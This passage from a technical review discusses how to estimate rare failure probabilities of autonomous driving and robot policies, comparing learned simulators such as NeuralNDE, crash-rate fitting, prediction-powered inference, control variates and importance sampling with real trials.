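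The assumption about the score error is the hardest to meet in a learned simulator. An engineer solving an equation on a grid can prove a limit on the error and reduce it with a finer grid. A neural network has no such limit, and its average error on recorded data is a poor guide to its largest error near a crash. The bound also assumes the base distribution is known, so it does not cover error in the spread of the gusts. If the simulator has internal noise, the same scenario can get different scores, and the bound applies only if X includes that noise and the engineer can match it to the noise in reality.

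*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) combines this kind of error with sampling error in one bound. The bound requires an approximate model that is accurate near the failure boundary and a proposal distribution that covers that model's failures.

Some guarantees about simulators don't limit the error in a failure probability. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a random simulator's average next state and a mathematical model's prediction. This bound can be useful for designing a controller, but gusts with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 both average zero, so a comparison of averages would show no gap between two simulators whose failure probabilities differ by a factor of five.

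### One average or several estimates?

As the example with 100 driver models showed, a single failure probability can mix chance in the world with uncertainty about the model. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the exact standard deviation of the gusts and has five equally plausible simulators.

| Standard deviation of the gusts | Failures per 100,000 (p_M) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
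| 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 2.4 |
| 1.10 | 5.3 |
| Average of the five | 1.8 |

Drawing one of the five simulators at random for each rollout, as O'Kelly and colleagues did with their network weights, gives only the average of the five probabilities. If the simulators are equally plausible, that average is the right probability for a single future run, but it doesn't show that the probabilities differ by a factor of nearly fifty or that the two highest contribute 84% of the average.

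The distinction matters once the policy runs many times, because every run has the same unknown p_R. If p_R were known to be 1.8 in 100,000, the chance of no failure in 100,000 runs would be 16%, and the chance of six or more would be 1%. If the five simulators are equally plausible, these chances are 41% and 9%. A regulator who sees only the average would underestimate both the chance that the policy is very safe and the chance that it is dangerous. If the engineer can reweight the same rollouts, reporting p_M for each simulator takes little extra work.

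Beck and Zuev separate uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about behaviour that the model leaves out. The list of estimates is limited because an ensemble of networks trained on the same log mostly represents uncertainty about the parameters.

Suppose that once in 50,000 drives, a tyre bursts and the policy fails. A log of 10,000 drives has an 82% chance of containing no burst. If it contains none, every network trained on it may give a p_M of about 1 in 100,000, although p_R is 3 in 100,000. Neither the average of these estimates nor their spread reveals the error. Training each network on a different resample of the log doesn't help, because no resample contains a burst either. To include bursts in the simulator, someone has to know about them from another source.

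### NeuralNDE

Internal checks cannot expose such errors. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) demonstrates this in particle physics, using a learned model deliberately altered by mixing 5% of one component into another. Simulated experiments from the altered model agreed with that model's predictions, while experiments from the original simulator had a different tail. In driving, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports that its accelerated tests gave the same accident rate as ordinary tests in the same simulated traffic. This is good evidence that the accelerated method estimates p_M correctly, but it is not evidence about p_R.

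The best-known comparison with recorded crashes used the simulator NeuralNDE. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built it for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using roadside sensors that tracked every vehicle, and described it in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. The simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The mix of crash types also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020.

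In NeuralNDE, a network predicts a normal distribution for each vehicle's next position, and the simulator draws from it every 0.4 seconds. Alone, this network produces far too many crashes, because its training data contain few dangerous situations. So when the next step would be a crash, the simulator accepts it only with a certain probability. If it rejects the crash, a second network pushes the vehicles apart.

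Yan and colleagues chose the acceptance probability to match the recorded crash rate. After each batch of simulations, they updated it by the rule

new acceptance = old acceptance × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate.

If the simulated rate was three times too high, for example, they cut the acceptance probability to a third. They then set a separate acceptance probability for each type of crash:

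acceptance for type j = overall acceptance × recorded share of type j / simulated share of type j.

The agreement in crash rate and crash types is therefore the result of fitting. If the uncorrected network had crashed ten times more often, the procedure would have cut the acceptance probability by another factor of ten and produced a similar match.

Other comparisons are better evidence because the researchers did not adjust the acceptance probabilities to match them. The simulator also reproduced the severity of crashes, the distances between vehicles in near misses, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Severity is not completely independent of the fitting, since some types of crash are usually worse than others. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, so the network had more examples to learn from.

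Even a perfect match would apply only to human drivers at this roundabout, but an engineer wants to know how often a new policy will crash. Two simulators could have the same human crash rate but differ in how crashes happen. In one, careless drivers might drift out of their lane over two seconds, and in the other they might swerve within half a second. A policy that reacts faster than people do could avoid most crashes in the first simulator but few in the second. Matching the human crash rate can't show which simulator is right for that policy. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around an automated car, so the simulator may need further development.

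### Crash rates in later simulators

Several later simulators also fit their crash rates to data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives every simulated driver a small chance of ignoring nearby vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. It sets these chances so that the rate, types and locations of crashes match several years of Michigan crash data. Such lapses are a more plausible cause of crashes than a rule that accepts or rejects each crash at the last moment, so this approach may carry over better to a new policy. But the match is again not a prediction, because the chances were set to produce it.

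*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that simulated traffic may produce dangerous events at the wrong rate because the recordings contain so few of them. It corrects the rate by scaling the probability of each human error, assuming that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to how often the error occurs. This is reasonable when a single error causes the crash. But if a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, halving the probability of inattention cuts such crashes to a quarter rather than half.

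*TeraSim* (2025) claims that its crash rates are unbiased because its simulated traffic follows the statistics of real driving. The claim depends on that premise, which is hardest to check for the rare behaviour that causes crashes.

Matching other statistics is weaker evidence. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which closely reproduces the proportions of 16 types of crash, but a simulator could match those proportions exactly and still produce a hundred times too many crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting crash frequency from simulated near misses. In its tests, a learned traffic model and an older rule-based one both matched the traffic volumes at every intersection even though their vehicles moved quite differently, so matching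 volumes is a poor test of behaviour.

Chen and colleagues report realistic crash rates from their power-law simulator without later correction. They criticise an earlier simulator, whose description fits NeuralNDE, for relying on an acceptance rate, and suggest that the acceptance rate may have been needed because normal distributions make risky behaviour too rare. But NeuralNDE's crash rate was too high before correction. A simulator can make sudden extreme actions too rare and still produce too many crashes, for example if small errors accumulate and its drivers fail to correct them.

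An uncorrected match is stronger evidence than a fitted one, but the power law can't be right for arbitrarily large deviations. For one data set, it implies an acceleration more than 1,000 predicted standard deviations from the mean about once in 78,000 steps. No car can accelerate or brake that hard unless the predicted standard deviation is tiny. A realistic simulator therefore has to cap these accelerations, and its crash rate may depend on the cap chosen.

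## Can a few real trials correct the estimate?

Engineers can estimate how often a new policy will fail by running it in reality, but not by checking that the simulator matches recorded crashes. Real trials take time and can damage hardware, so an engineer can usually run tens or hundreds of them, compared with thousands or millions of simulated rollouts.

### What real trials show on their own

Suppose the engineer draws n scenarios from the base distribution, runs the policy in each, and sees no failure. The chance of that result is (1 − p_R)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p_R is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so n ln(1 − p_R) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p_R, ln(1 − p_R) is close to −p_R, and the bound becomes

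p_R ≤ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the real failure probability could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free trials, or more than three months of continuous testing at five minutes per trial. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to 4.7/n. Developers must also restart the count whenever they retrain the policy, because the new version may fail in new places.

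Most robotics studies run far fewer trials, typically 20 to 40 according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure probability of 9.5%.

### Adding a correction to the simulated estimate

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The engineer runs n scenarios both in reality and in the simulator, and N further scenarios in the simulator only. Let I_R(x) equal 1 if scenario x fails in reality, and I_M(x) equal 1 if it fails in the simulator. The estimate is

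p̂_R = (1/N) Σ I_M(X′j) + (1/n) Σ [I_R(Xi) − I_M(Xi)].

The first term averages p_M and the second averages p_R − p_M, so the sum is unbiased for p_R however wrong the simulator is.

For example, suppose a policy fails in 33% of 2,000 simulations. In 60 paired trials, it fails 18 times in the simulator (30%) and 12 times on the robot (20%). The correction is −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 33% to 23%. This is higher than the robot's 20% because the 60 scenarios were slightly easier than average in simulation.

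With many simulations, nearly all the remaining error comes from the second term, so the method saves real trials only if the differences between paired outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do.

*Control variates*, an older technique, multiply the simulated outcomes in both terms by a coefficient β. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best β multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by

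1 − ρ²N/(N + n),

where ρ is the correlation between paired outcomes. If the two are unrelated, the best β is zero and nothing is lost. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that predictions explaining half of the variation in the outcomes roughly halve the number of trials needed.

### Results on robots and cars

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies for picking up and putting down objects with a Franka robot arm. One had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato, and they tried it on many other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they trained further on seven objects. Their simulator had hand-built physics and 3D models of the objects generated from photographs. Each attempt got a score from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success).

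The table shows averages over repeated selections of 60 paired results. For the tomato policy, each result was an average over five starting positions.

| | Tomato policy | π0, four positions | π0, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation with simulation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
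| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the tomato policy, the variances suggest a saving of almost half in a large sample. The actual saving was smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues use intervals with a guarantee for small samples. These intervals must allow for the range of possible values, and differences can range from −1 to 1.

To make the pairs comparable, they also used the same random seeds in both environments and averaged the simulated results over 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square around each real one. They expect that without this averaging, a single pass-or-fail trial would correlate poorly with its simulated counterpart.

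Luo and colleagues got larger savings with a learned simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9. Adding 781 extra simulations to 138 real drives cut the variance by 83%, which would have taken 807 real drives without the simulator. But the simulator had reconstructed those same drives, under the same driving policy. The correlation may be lower for a new policy that takes the car somewhere the recorded drives didn't go.

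Their test on a four-legged robot went less well. The correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07. After they trained a network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real error, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance of the final estimate fell by only 6%. Plain averaging would achieve the same reduction with about 12 more trials. Luo and colleagues say it would take 38% more trials, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 pairs used for training.

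### Why the gain fades for rare failures

The policy in the last column of the robot table is the closest to one that someone might want to certify. It almost always succeeded, and the simulator did not help improve the estimate.

Failures are rarer still in the base-rate example, where p_R is 10 in 100,000. p_M is 107 in 100,000, mostly because the simulator turns 1 in 1,000 successes into failures. With 300 paired trials, the chance of seeing any real failure is about 3%. If the engineer has run enough simulations to know p_M exactly, prediction-powered inference gives one of the following results in more than 99% of cases.

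| Disagreements among the 300 pairs | Chance | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 107 |
| One spurious failure | 22% | −226 |
| Two spurious failures | 3% | −560 |
| One missed failure | 0.7% | 440 |

None of these is close to 10. The estimator is unbiased only because large errors in both directions cancel over many repetitions. In the most common case, all the differences are zero, so their sample variance is also zero, and the usual formula would give a standard error near zero for an estimate that is 11 times too high. Intervals with a small-sample guarantee stay wide, which avoids this false precision.

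Choosing the best β prevents the correction from making things worse, but it gains little. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, point out that for a failure probability, the two models must agree on which scenarios fail. It isn't enough for their numerical outputs to rise and fall together. For rare failures, the squared correlation works out as

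ρ² ≈ precision × recall.

In this example, the reduction in real trials is 0.065 × 0.7, or 4.6%. Plain testing needs a million real trials to estimate a p_R of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%, and using the simulator would reduce that to about 954,000. Even with 90% precision and 90% recall, 190,000 real trials would still be needed.

Luo and colleagues say that extreme outcomes are outside the scope of their method. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which cases to check, similarly reports that on one data set of rare events, its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

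### Letting reality decide the outcome

A simulator that is bad at predicting individual outcomes may still show roughly where the dangerous scenarios are. The engineer can use it to fit a proposal distribution q, then draw scenarios from q and run them in reality. The importance sampling identity holds with the real outcome in place of the simulated one:

p_R = E_q[w(X) I_R(X)].

The estimate is the average, over n real trials, of each trial's weight times its failure indicator. It uses no simulated outcomes, so p_M drops out.

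*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes this approach for pairs of computer models, where a fast model builds the proposal and a trusted model supplies the outcomes. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that errors in the fast model make the estimator less efficient but leave it unbiased, as long as the proposal covers every scenario that can occur.

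In the gust example, the real policy fails above 4.265. Suppose the limit is different in the simulator, and the engineer uses the cross-entropy method to fit her proposal to that limit, keeping the proposal's variance at 1.

| Failures begin in the simulator at | p_M per 100,000 | Mean of q | Real trials for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.23 | 490 |
| 4.265 (correct) | 1.0 | 4.48 | 480 |
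| 4.6 | 0.21 | 4.80 | 530 |

The simulated failure probability is three times too high in the first row and about five times too low in the last. In every row, the real trials give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, and the simulator's error adds at most about 50 trials. Counting real failures under ordinary conditions would take ten million trials.

About half of these trials end in a real failure, which could mean roughly 280 crashes. The engineer needs a way for trials to fail safely, such as a net, a foam obstacle or a safety score that counts near misses. Another solution is the test that put a real car among virtual traffic, where the danger came from simulated drivers but the outcome still depended on how the real car responded.

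### What happens when a condition fails

The weights require a known base distribution. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 1.1 and the engineer assumes 1, her estimate will still be 1 in 100,000, although p_R is 5.3 in 100,000. The outcomes she observed were real, but she chose the gusts herself, so the trials contain no information about how often such gusts occur. That information has to come from records of ordinary operation.

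She must also be able to stage the scenarios. A test team can set when a pedestrian dummy starts moving, but it can't reproduce a chosen sequence of a thousand gusts, and the latent noise in a world model has no counterpart on a test track. The proposal can therefore alter only what the team controls. Everything else, such as sensor noise or tyre grip, varies by itself during the trial and cancels from the weight, provided that it varies on the track as it does in normal operation. The same staged scenario can then fail in one trial and pass in another, so the square-root rule of Uesato and colleagues gives the best proposal.

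Inaccurate staging biases the estimate even if the errors average zero. Suppose each staged gust differs from the planned one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate rises from 1.0 to about 1.4 in 100,000, just as random errors in the simulator raised p_M. If the team measures each actual gust, the engineer can correct this by calculating the weights from the measured values and the actual distribution of the staged gusts.

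The last condition is that the proposal covers the real failures, including those the simulator misses. If the simulator reproduces only one side of the two-sided gust example, the estimate from real trials will also be half the true value. Mixing in a share α of the base distribution makes the estimator reliable in principle, but only about αn trials then test the scenarios that looked safe. If none of those trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failures in that part of scenario space is about 3/(αn), which is 6% for 500 trials and α = 0.1.

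This limit is hard to avoid because p0 and q each sum to 1, so a proposal that makes some scenarios more common must make others rarer. A failure mode in the scenarios made rarer takes longer to find than it would in ordinary testing.

A guaranteed bound is therefore much weaker than an estimate. Even under ideal conditions, Dietrich and colleagues' bound cannot fall below 1.7% with 500 real trials at 95% confidence, while 500 ordinary trials without a failure would give a bound of 0.6%. The engineer can estimate a p_R of 1 in 100,000 from 500 well-chosen trials, but only if she assumes that she has correctly located the failures using the simulator.

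The assurance company DNV, which took part in that work, lists similar conditions in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The test setup must resemble the real system closely enough, the assumed operating conditions must be appropriate, and the statistical assumptions must hold. DNV argues that a conditional bound is still more useful than a report that no failures occurred, because others can examine and challenge its assumptions.

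### Getting more from each expensive trial

Most recent methods of this kind treat a detailed simulator as the trusted system, so their results show what real trials could achieve in principle. In one test, Dietrich and colleagues took starting conditions that were safe for a following car in a simple model with braking of 8 metres per second squared. They then tested these conditions with braking of only 3, and collisions occurred near the edge of the supposedly safe set. With ten times as many rollouts, the gap between their upper bound and the true probability shrank about tenfold, compared with about threefold for ordinary testing.

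An engineer with several simulators can use them in order from fastest to slowest. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe a multifidelity version of the cross-entropy method, which refines the proposal on faster models before using slower ones. The engineer might start with a world model, continue with a detailed physics simulator, and test only scenarios from the final proposal on the robot. In *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Cheng and Doostan (2025) use the gradient of a fast model to draw scenarios. They report lower errors, especially with many variables and few runs of the slower model. World models often provide such gradients.

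Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, object that many methods use one set of expensive runs to learn where failures lie and another to estimate their probability. They use every run for both. After each batch they update a statistical model of the safety score, and with it the proposal. To keep earlier runs in the estimate, they replace q(x) in the weight by the average of all the proposals used so far:

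q̄(x) = ν1 q1(x) + … + νK qK(x),

where νj is the share of runs drawn from the j-th proposal. This also makes the weights less unequal. Their aim is to estimate small probabilities from hundreds of expensive runs instead of thousands, which is a realistic number for a physical robot.

Renganathan and Booth also prove that, with an unlimited number of runs, their method will sample every part of scenario space and so will find every failure region. A few hundred runs can still miss an isolated failure mode.

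### Looking for failures that the simulator misses

Another use of real trials is to search for the missed failures directly. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine a cheap *proxy*, such as a simulator, with a small number of tests on the *target*, the system that matters. They start with a few random target tests, train a network to predict the target's outcome, and repeat four steps:

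1. Select candidate scenarios that lie far from the groups of scenarios already tested, or between them.
2. Estimate the risk of each candidate by combining the network's predictions with proxy results for similar scenarios. The proxy gets a weight β that depends on how well the two agree in that neighbourhood.
3. Sort the candidates whose estimated risk is above a threshold into groups, and run one from each group on the target.
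4. Add the outcomes to the data and retrain the network.

A scenario that looks safe in the proxy can still get a high risk estimate if similar scenarios failed on the target. In a robot grasping task, the method found cases where the grasp succeeded in the proxy but failed on the target, though the target was also a simulator.

Only one of the four tasks used a physical robot as the target, a four-legged Unitree Go2 following speed commands. About 60% of the method's 30 tests produced failures, compared with 50% for a competing method called BAMS. The most severe failures occurred in 20% of the method's tests and in none of BAMS's. The experiment was repeated only twice, so the difference in overall failure rates is weak evidence.

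Those failures may also reveal little about normal operation. In the examples shown, the robot came close to the cardboard boxes around the test area, and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The proxy also ran a different controller from the robot's, so the simulation was not the only difference between them.

How much the proxy helped depended on how well it matched the target. In a task with real road images, the proxy was a synthetic copy of the images, and the correlation between proxy and target was about 0.5. Using the proxy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%. In a driving task with a correlation of about 0.15, the method found failures in 32% of tests with the proxy and 35% without it, although the proxy slightly increased the variety of failures found.

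Parashar and colleagues do not estimate p_R, and as with other adaptive searches, the share of failures in their tests cannot be used as an estimate of it. But an engineer could build a proposal distribution from the final risk estimates.

The failures in these tasks were also common. In the driving task, random tests found a failure more than 20% of the time. If p_R were 1 in 10,000, only about one in a thousand sets of ten random starting tests would include a real failure. Without a failure, a network trained on pass-or-fail outcomes would predict that everything is safe, β would be zero, and the method would ignore the proxy. A numerical safety score, such as the robot's tracking error, can still provide some guidance, because near misses are much more common than failures.
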